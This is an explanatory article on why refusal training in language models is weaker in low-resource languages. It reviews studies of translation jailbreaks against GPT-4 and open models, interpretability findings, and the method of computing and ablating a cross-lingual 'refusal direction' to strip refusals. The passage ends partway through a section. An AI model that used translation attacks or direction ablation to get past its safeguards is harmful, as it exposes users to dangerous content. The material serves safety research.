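# Why safety training works unevenly across languages: explanations from inside the model

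## Refusal training and how much weaker it is in some languages

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and picks up grammar, facts and some command of any language that appears often enough. After pretraining, the model does not consistently refuse requests. Safety training, which follows pretraining, teaches it to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Sometimes developers train the model on sample answers. Sometimes they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model toward the kind that people prefer.

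Most of this work has concentrated on English, and refusal does not carry over evenly to other languages. A model that declines a harmful request in English will often answer the same request in Swahili, Yoruba or Amharic, so speakers of those languages get weaker protection. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, cites a case in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Anyone with a translation tool can also exploit the weakness.

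### What goes on inside the model

A model takes in text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, several thousand of them in the models that appear most often below. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of that size. Each layer has two parts. One, attention, brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The other, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. If h(k) stands for the vector at some token after layer k, then

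h(k+1) = h(k) + the output of layer k+1.

This running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and its values at a given moment are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to assign a probability to every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. The first word of a reply therefore depends on the vector at the last token of the prompt. Since refusals tend to open with a few stock words, such as "Sorry", researchers who study refusal look at that position more than at any other.

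A direction in this space is a vector v of length one. To measure how far an activation h lies along v, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results, which gives h·v. In an example with two dimensions instead of thousands, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), the part of h at right angles to v, whose product with v is zero. This subtraction is called ablation. Researchers can also add a multiple of v, and in either case they watch whether the model's behaviour changes.

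Directions are useful here because some of them track properties of the text that a person would recognise, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers can also score text in any language along the same v, so they can compare an English request's score with that of its Yoruba translation.

### How large the gap is

In an early measurement, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English benchmark, into twelve languages with Google Translate and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. Human annotators labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the instructions in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu.

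The best-known number from that paper, 79%, is the share of instructions that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). It fairly describes what a persistent attacker with a translation tool could achieve, but the rate for each language alone was much lower. Counted the same way, the share was 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource languages other than English.

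In Hmong, GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the instructions, but it engaged with just 29%. The remaining two thirds of its answers were classed as unclear. Unclear answers in the low-resource languages included nonsense, translations of the request back into English, and misreadings, such as taking a request for a malicious "script" to be about the theatre. Most of the later figures are refusal rates, which don't show how often the model gave usable help.

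Studies define "low-resource" differently. The term generally means a language with little text in the training data, but developers seldom publish what their training data contain, so researchers use a proxy, most often the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, call a language high-resource if its share exceeds 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Yong and colleagues used a different classification in their GPT-4 study, based on data availability, which puts some languages in different tiers. For example, Bengali is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs but mid-resource in the GPT-4 study, and Arabic is medium-resource by the cut-offs but high-resource in the GPT-4 study. Unless noted otherwise, the tiers below follow the Common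 Crawl cut-offs.

Machine translation might cause some of the failures, so Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate their 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, is still in use. They measured the unsafe rate, the share of all answers that contained harmful content or directly addressed the unsafe query. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 0.63% in English and averaged 4.34% in other high-resource languages, 11.32% in medium-resource languages and 14.92% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's rates, in the same order, were 0.95%, 3.60%, 4.13% and 10.16%. Both models thus gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in the other high-resource languages, and more than ten times as often as in English.

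These rates are much lower than the 53% for Zulu, probably in part because of the choice of prompts. In a pilot with 15 prompts that people had written to get past safety training, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. The size of the gap depends on how adversarial the prompts are as well as on the language.

Both of those studies tested closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. Research on the internal causes needs open models, and much of it relies on PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They collected harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar sources, took harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and translated everything into 13 languages with Google Translate. They gave three open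 models 572 harmful test requests in each language, translated the answers back into English and ran an automatic classifier on them. The table gives compliance rates, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

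The models refuse harmful requests almost as reliably in German as in English. They do far worse in Yoruba, even Gemma, which was otherwise the most reliable of the three. Korean falls in between, with results that depend heavily on the model. The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain these differences, because Llama complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, but only 6.1% in Arabic, a medium-resource one. Wang and colleagues therefore also use the term "safety-aligned languages" for those in which a given model already refuses harmful requests reliably. A language can be safety-aligned for Gemma but not for Llama.

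The original PolyRefuse included only one low-resource language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended it to 23 languages: ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They measured both harmful refusal, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and harmless refusal, the share of harmless requests that it declines. Earlier work had mostly not measured harmless refusal. The table shows both, with harmful refusal first.

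| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% / 0.9% | 74.4% / 2.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |
| Mean | 87.9% / 1.1% | 78.9% / 1.7% | 43.9% / 9.8% |

Most of the drop in refusal rates comes between the medium- and low-resource tiers. Rates also vary widely within the low tier, where Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili and Qwen refused 4.4% in Amharic. Translation quality can explain only part of this, because harmful prompts translated back into English scored 88 to 94 out of 100 for similarity to the originals in the low-resource languages, against 93 to 96 in the high-resource ones.

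The two PolyRefuse tables do not match exactly because the studies used different automatic judges. In the first, Llama complies with 29.2% of harmful requests in Korean, while in the second it refuses only 50.5%. It is much safer to compare languages within one study than to compare results across the two.

### Why a general breakdown does not explain it

An obvious explanation is that the models are bad at these languages. A model that cannot follow instructions in Khmer will not follow its safety training in Khmer either, and this could be the whole explanation.

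The refusal rate on harmless requests is a check on this idea. If a model understood no Khmer, it would refuse harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. Gemma refused 74.3% of harmful requests in Khmer and 5.4% of harmless ones. Averaged over all three models and six low-resource languages, the difference is 34 percentage points, compared with 87 in high-resource languages. The models are still responding to the content of requests, but in low-resource languages they answer many harmful requests as well as ordinary ones.

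Refusal of harmless requests does get worse, rising from about 1% in the highest-resource tier to about 10% in the lowest, and Yoruba accounts for much of the rise (without it, the low-resource average is 6.5%). The breakdown theory may be right for a few combinations of model and language. Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates in Amharic (4.4% and 5.4%) and in Yoruba (43.5% and 39.8%), so its refusals in those languages give almost no information about whether a request was harmful.

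A model can also have a low refusal rate while giving useless answers, because replying with nonsense does not count as refusing. In a later experiment, Aziz and colleagues gave the same models Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, in four of the low-resource languages. The unmodified models scored between 23% and 35% on questions with four options, where guessing would score about 25%.

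But the exam seems to be a poor measure of whether a model can understand a request. Gemma scored 28.9% on it in Swahili, barely above chance, yet refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones. That separation is nearly as clean as many it achieved in European languages, and to manage it, the model must extract a fair amount of meaning from Swahili. The human annotators of the GPT-4 study also found that many of the answers in low-resource languages were coherent, on topic and harmful. So poor language ability probably explains some of the failures, perhaps most of them in the worst cases, but leaves a large share unexplained.

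### What is known about current frontier models

The three open models above are small and no longer new. In the strongest systems, the problem has largely gone away for the better-resourced languages, at least on plain requests. In February 2026 Anthropic published results by language for Claude Opus 4.6 in its system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies a release. The results give the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without doing harm.

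| Language | Harmless response rate | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% |
| Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% |

English has the lowest score, although by less than one percentage point. If anything, the model was slightly too cautious in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, where it refused more benign requests. But Anthropic describes this test as saturated, meaning that nearly every recent model passes it, and ran the harder version only in English. All seven languages are also in the high or medium tier, so the results don't show what happens in Yoruba or Khmer.

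Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers the same seven languages, none of them low-resource, but its section on harmful requests doesn't break the results down by language. It gives only pooled rates of harmless responses: 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% with the instructions that the company's own chat service adds. A pooled rate of 94.67% could mean that the model fails about 5% of the time in every language or, if the prompts are split evenly, that it fails 37% of the time in one language and never in the other six. Nothing in the Opus 4.6 table suggests such a large difference between languages, but the pooled rate is consistent with one.

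*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To separate the effect of translation from ordinary failures, Migone measured how often a model gave an unsafe answer to the translated version of a request it had handled safely in English. Mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The failures clustered in certain language families, and the clusters were similar across models, though part of that pattern may come from machine translation that degenerates in those languages. The ranking of the models also depended on how Migone calculated the rate, with nine of the ten changing places across three reasonable methods.

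*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) ran the MultiJail prompts through 61 configurations of closed models from five families and collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, the opposite of what the 2023 results suggested.

The two findings may differ because the studies used different methods and languages. Migone discards every request that already failed in English, so the method can detect only models that get worse in translation, whereas Koyejo compares in both directions. MultiJail also has only three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while Migone's 78 presumably include many with far less text on the web. Most likely, developers have closed the gap for many models in the larger languages, but it remains wide in the smaller ones,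 which few people test. Lemofouet and colleagues also conclude that the gap persists, and they note that African languages in particular have few safety benchmarks.

### The puzzle

GPT-4 could read a harmful instruction in Zulu and write a relevant answer to it. Gemma can tell most harmful requests from harmless ones in Khmer, but still answers about a quarter of the harmful ones. In these cases the model knows the language well enough to do what the user asks, and it refuses the same requests in English. Different languages also seem to share a refusal mechanism. Wang and colleagues found that removing a single direction, computed from English prompts alone, made models comply far more often in every language they tried.

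The model may fail to detect that the Yoruba request is harmful, even though it processes the request well enough to answer it. Or it may detect the harm, but this doesn't trigger the refusal that it would in English. Either way, the user gets an answer instead of a refusal, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two failures. Telling them apart requires measurements inside the model, starting with how it processes a prompt that is not in English.

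## How a model processes a prompt in another language, layer by layer

To complete the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is) with *grand*, a model has to recognise the French words, identify the task as finding an opposite, find the opposite of "small" and put the result into French. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces this prompt and its English and Chinese equivalents through the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model.

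Roughly, the early layers handle French words, the middle layers handle meanings that French shares with other languages, and the late layers turn the result back into French words. If the harmfulness of a request is one of those shared meanings, a refusal rule the model learned in English should also work in French, and perhaps in Yoruba.

### From tokens to words

A tokenizer, a separate program that developers finalize before pretraining, splits the prompt into tokens. Its vocabulary consists mostly of strings that were frequent in a sample of text, so a common English word is usually a single token, while a word from a language with little text in the sample is split into several. Even the French word *contraire* is more than one token for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

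*The African Language Tax* (2026) counted tokens per word in English and 21 African languages with 11 tokenizers. With one of OpenAI's tokenizers, English averaged 1.22 tokens per word and the median African language averaged 2.29. Hausa came closest to English, at 1.35 times its figure. Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script, needed 6 to 10 tokens per word with most tokenizers. N'Ko, which has its own script, needed 8.7 to 10.9 with all 11.

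Many of these pieces mean nothing by themselves, so the model first has to put them back together into words, a process researchers call detokenization. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the feed-forward networks supply a representation of the whole word, which then appears in the residual stream at the word's last token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process to layer 1 for English in Llama-2-7B. Across twelve models, it took between 1 and 10 layers, depending on how the model encodes token order.

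Busigin and Pinter also trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects information in activations, to tell from the early layers whether the model had assembled a word successfully. The probe's AUC was 0.94 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random success above a random failure.

The early layers have more work to do when the tokenizer splits words into more pieces. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in each language, but it still split many Arabic words into small fragments. The models used the layers up to layer 3 largely to reassemble those words, which left fewer layers to process their meaning.

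Heavy splitting doesn't explain the pattern of refusals well, though it probably makes some requests harder to understand. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, and the Latin-script languages in *The African Language Tax* mostly needed between 1.2 and 4 tokens per word, far fewer than Amharic. Yet all three open models in the original PolyRefuse tests complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba.

### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

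To choose the next token, a model compares its final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. If u(t) is the stored vector for token t, and h(L) is the residual stream after the last layer L, then

score of t = u(t)·h(L),

and the model turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The vectors in the middle layers have the same length as the final one. Researchers can therefore do this calculation early, with h(k) in place of h(L), and see which token the model would favour if it stopped at layer k. The technique is called the logit lens, after the technical name for these scores.

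Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One type of prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave a fifth French word and left its translation blank. If the fifth word was *fleur* (flower), the correct next token was 花. The Chinese tests used only words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so the researchers could follow the probabilities of 花 and "flower" from layer to layer. The largest version of Llama-2, which has 80 layers, went through three phases.

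| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Most likely version of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

Random guessing among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give an entropy of about 15 bits, so the lens shows almost nothing in the first half of the network. Then the English word appears, although the prompt contains no English, and the Chinese word becomes more probable only near the end. A fill-in-the-blank task gave the same pattern, but when the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

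The lens detects only the part of h(k) that aligns with the stored token vectors. Wendler and colleagues found that this alignment stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. Most of what the middle layers encode is therefore something other than the next word. They concluded that these layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They did not conclude that the model first translates the prompt into English.

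### Swapping activations between prompts

The logit lens shows what a researcher can read from a vector, which may differ from what the later layers do with it. Activation patching tests how changing the vector affects the model's answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the vector at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and see how the second run's answer changes.

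In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied vectors between translation prompts in the 32-layer version of Llama-2. In their example, one prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs. When they copied it at any layer up to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16, it answered *limone*, the Italian for lemon, and from about layer 17 it answered *libro*, the Italian for book. The model therefore settles the output language at the last token several layers before the concept reaches that token, and the language can change while the concept stays the same.

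This still leaves two possibilities. The model may have one representation of "book" that serves every language. Or it may have a German "book", a French "book" and so on, with a separate route for translating between each pair of languages. Averaging can tell them apart. Suppose the vector for "book" in language i is

h(i) = c + l(i),

where c stands for the concept and l(i) for the language. The average over several languages is then c plus a blend of the language parts, and the concept comes through intact. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would be a muddle.

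Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a concept across prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, then patched the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. This raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. The same happened in several other models, including Llama 3 and Aya 23, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual. When they patched averaged vectors into a prompt for a definition, the model could also define the concept.

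Anthropic's researchers made finer swaps in the prompt about "small" using features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in the model's activations. Each feature is active on a recognisable kind of text. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in French and Chinese as well. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. They could also change the output language without changing the rest. But the synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' natural strength, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

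In November 2026, Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, extended patching to newer models and a few poorly covered languages. They looked for passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, for example into English from Hindi and from Kashmiri. They then copied the last-token vector from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, the effect of the copy depended on where they made it:

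- At layers 15 and 16, a vector from a prompt asking for English switched the output to English. It worked equally well if it came from an unrelated passage.
- At layer 17, a vector from the same passage began to improve the translation, while one from another passage made it worse.
- The choice between closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came only around layer 24.

Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 went through the same stages in the same order, though the stages were less distinct in Llama. But the order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues cite other work in which the concept came before the language on factual questions.

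Qian and Scherrer chose multiple-choice reading questions that Gemma 3 got wrong in one language and right in another, and copied the vector from the successful run into the failed one. Accuracy was 22% when they copied at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With vectors from a different question, accuracy never exceeded about 26%, close to chance with four options. So halfway through the network, a single vector holds most of what the model needs to answer, and the later layers can use it even in a prompt where the model had failed. For these questions, the failures mostly arose earlier, as the model turned the text into that vector.

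Kashmiri behaved differently as an output language. Gemma 3 translated into it very poorly, and any vector from a better-supported language overrode it at layer 17, with no separation between language and content. The sequence may therefore require the model to have a minimum level of competence in a language.

### How much the languages share

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that models map inputs with the same meaning to nearby points in a common space, even when the inputs are in different languages or one is code or an image. To test this for languages, they measured how closely the vectors for each of 5,260 pairs of matching English and Chinese sentences pointed in the same direction, then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched sentences. In all four language models they tested, the remaining similarity was highest in the middle layers.

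They also checked that the models use this common space. They computed a vector from the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it while Llama-3 continued Spanish or Chinese text. This vector shifted the mood of the text about as well as one computed from Spanish or Chinese words did.

The Transformer Circuits Thread study compared the features active on the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, it divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts, which suggests that larger models share more features across languages.

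The shared stage can come before the middle layers. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, using a language model to label the concepts that were active in both a sentence and its translation. Concepts related to meaning were shared most in the early layers and less toward the middle. The depth of the shared stage seems to depend on what researchers count as sharing.

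There is less evidence on languages with little training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. The English model and the models for Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic arranged sentences with the same meaning in similar patterns. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, matched sentences scored 0.39 to 0.58 higher than shuffled ones, about the same as for languages with more text. Models trained on more text were more alike. This suggests that nothing about Swahili or Amharic prevents a model from organising meanings much as it does in English. It doesn't show that a multilingual model trained on only a little Amharic places Amharic and English requests along the same directions.

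Models that handle many languages vary in how much processing they share across them. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used the logit lens to track the correct answers to maths problems through the layers. The correct answer rose in rank among the model's predictions in much the same way in every language. But models tended to reach it earlier and more reliably in high-resource languages, where their activations were also more similar to those for English.

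### Do the middle layers "think in English"?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the language of the prompt. They applied the logit lens to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and found that the words carrying most of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English. They also found that steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors computed from text in the language of the prompt.

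But a shared space doesn't require English, and if the middle layers lean toward a language, it is the one that dominated the training data. Wu and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, where English text passed through states closest to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, showed no clear dominant language in its middle layers, yet translations still had similar vectors. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English at all. Sharing between languages still rose and fell across the layers in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6 of 12.

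Part of the apparent lean toward English may come from the measuring tool. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same activations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, adds a correction trained to make each layer's vector resemble the final one. The third compares each vector with the typical activations for each language, without using the vocabulary. English appeared most in the logit lens results, while the other two methods gave results closer to the languages of the task. The tuned lens is also biased, because its training pushes it toward the language of the final answer. The comparison can't show which method is right, because there is no independent way to check which language a vector is "in".

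Anthropic's findings suggest a way to reconcile these results. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for producing a word meaning "large" often had stronger direct links to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, which relied more on additional language-specific features. The logit lens skips the later layers, where much of the language-specific processing happens. Its output could therefore be English even when the features it decodes are used for every language.

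The most plausible explanation of the logit lens results seems to be that concepts are shared across languages and English is the default output. This explains less well why Schut and colleagues found that English steering vectors worked better, since steering acts directly on the model's behaviour. But Wu and colleagues found that English vectors worked only about as well as native-language ones, so that advantage is not well established.

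### What this means for refusal

Suppose a model learned to refuse mostly from English examples. If its middle layers convert every prompt into something close to English, the refusal rule receives much the same input whatever the language. Refusal should then fail mainly where the conversion fails, so a model that answers a harmful Yoruba request competently should also be able to refuse it. A refusal direction computed from English prompts should also work better than one computed from prompts in any other language.

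If the middle layers instead use language-independent concepts, a direction computed from German or Thai prompts should work about as well as the English one. Refusal can still fail in a language the model understands. Training in English might have tied refusal partly to features that only English prompts activate, or to the English words that begin a refusal.

Under both views, removing the English refusal direction should weaken refusal in every language. Wang and colleagues found that it does, so their result doesn't favor either view. Sharing can also be partial under either view. For example, a Yoruba request might move the activations in the same direction as its English version, but not as far.

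The late layers could cause a separate problem. Harrasse and colleagues attribute poor results outside English partly to weak activation of language-specific features, most of which are in the late layers. Those layers also changed most when the team trained its models further on Arabic, Chinese or German. A model needs the same layers to put a refusal into words. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found that safety-related features are strongest in the late layers, while languages share them most in the middle layers.

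Most of the evidence for sharing comes from simple content in languages with plenty of text. Wendler and colleagues worked mainly with single words in Chinese, German, French and Russian. Dumas and colleagues warn that more complex concepts than the ones they tested might behave differently. Bayazit and colleagues studied 27 languages, none of them very low-resource. Qian and Scherrer included Kashmiri and Khmer, but they studied models that had only been pretrained and had not yet had any safety training.

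Recognising harmful intent often takes more than understanding individual words. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread study, Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. To refuse the same request in Khmer, a model has to recognise both substances, connect them, recall what happens when they mix and treat the request as dangerous. Any of those steps could work less well in Khmer than in English. Experiments on translating "flower" or finding the opposite of "small" don't test these steps, so they can't establish that models represent harmful intent equally well in every language.

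## The refusal direction and how far it is shared between languages

Researchers can also test whether languages share a mechanism for refusal. They find a direction in the residual stream that controls refusal in one language, remove it while the model processes harmful requests in another, and check whether the model still refuses.

The method comes from work on English. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

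### Computing the direction

Researchers start with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They run the model on every prompt, record the activation at one layer and token position, average within each set and subtract:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts.

For example, in two dimensions instead of thousands, if the harmful mean is (4, 3) and the harmless mean is (1, −1), the difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

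Averaging cancels most of what varies within a set, such as the topic, and keeps what differs between the sets. The sets may differ in style as well as harmfulness, because PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from safety benchmarks and its harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. The subtraction therefore gives only a candidate refusal direction, and researchers have to show by experiment that it affects refusal.

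Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate direction. The positions are the last few in the prompt, where fixed text marks the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Because this text comes after the request, attention can bring in information from all of it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which makes 160 candidates.

To compare candidates without generating and judging full answers, researchers use a refusal score. If P is the total probability that the model gives to typical refusal openers, such as "I" in English, as the first token of its reply, then

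refusal score = ln(P) − ln(1 − P).

The score is 2.2 when P is 0.9, zero when P is 0.5, and −1.4 when P is 0.2. A negative score means the model will probably not start with a refusal.

Refusals open with different words in different languages, so Wang and colleagues listed, for each language, the first tokens that were common in replies to harmful prompts but not in replies to harmless ones. The German list contained "Ich". Llama's Yoruba list contained the English "I", presumably because Llama often refused Yoruba requests in English.

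The best candidate is the one whose removal lowers the refusal score most on a separate set of harmful prompts. Arditi's team also required that adding the candidate make the model refuse harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a candidate might just encode the first word of a refusal. Both teams rejected candidates whose removal changed the model's other behaviour too much. They measured this change with KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

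Once researchers have chosen a vector, they can intervene in two ways. Ablation replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v. Researchers apply it at every layer and token position, because later layers could otherwise write the direction back into the residual stream. Addition replaces h with

h′ = h + αr,

where α sets the strength. Researchers apply it at every token position but only one layer, which is enough to induce refusal.

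When Wang and colleagues ablated the English vector in Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on harmful English prompts fell from 99% to 2%, while the model's score on the MMLU knowledge exam barely changed (from 68.5 to 68.0). They also ablated two of the rejected candidates. The model refused 100% of the prompts with one ablated and 55% with the other, and its exam score fell by more than two points in both cases. So the effect on refusal is specific to the chosen vector and doesn't come from general damage to the model, although this conclusion rests on only two comparison vectors.

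It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Aziz and colleagues compute their vector in the same way but call it a harmfulness direction. Ablating a harm direction might stop the model from detecting that a request is harmful, while ablating a refusal direction might leave the model able to detect the harm but answer anyway. The model complies in both cases, so ablation alone can't distinguish the two interpretations.

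### Moving the vector between languages

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless English prompts. They ablated it in models from four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2) while the models answered harmful requests in 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in every language, whatever its script. Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and ablation raised the rate to 87%.

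They then computed vectors from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each one in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% in all the other safety-aligned languages, and in Yoruba it rose from about 58% to over 90% on Gemma. Vectors from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Yoruba vector transferred poorly, though somewhat better on Gemma, the model that refuses most reliably in Yoruba.

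The German, Chinese and Thai vectors worked about as well as the English one, which suggests that the model uses language-independent concepts rather than converting other languages into something close to English. This evidence is weak because all the vectors pushed compliance close to its maximum, where modest differences between them would not show.

Aziz and colleagues computed a single vector from prompts in ten high-resource languages and ablated it at one layer at a time. At the most effective layer, refusal of harmful prompts in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. The pooled vector removed more refusals than the English one in Qwen and Gemma, and about as many in Llama. One possible explanation is that averaging kept a part that all the languages share, as it did when Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a concept. Another is that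 the pooled vector is more accurate because it draws on more prompts.

Addition also worked across languages. When Wang and colleagues added the English vector, Gemma's compliance rate fell to zero in most languages. German and Thai vectors had similar effects. Yoruba was again the exception, and Gemma's compliance there fell only from 58% to 28%. Wang's team concluded that it is hard to induce or remove refusal in a language where the model has little safety alignment. But Yoruba was the only such language in their data, and they warned that their findings might not extend to languages with very little text.

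### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic script. Ivanova translated the prompts by machine and, having no native knowledge of these languages, checked them through Russian, Turkish and Persian. The checks were weakest for Bashkir.

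Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These differences make the raw results hard to compare. In English, ablation could raise compliance by as much as 95 percentage points, but in Tajik it could add only 8. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the available room each vector closed:

normalised effect = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base),

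where c_base is the compliance rate before ablation and c_post is the rate after it. A value of 1 means that the model no longer refuses anything, 0 means no change and a negative value means that it refuses more than before.

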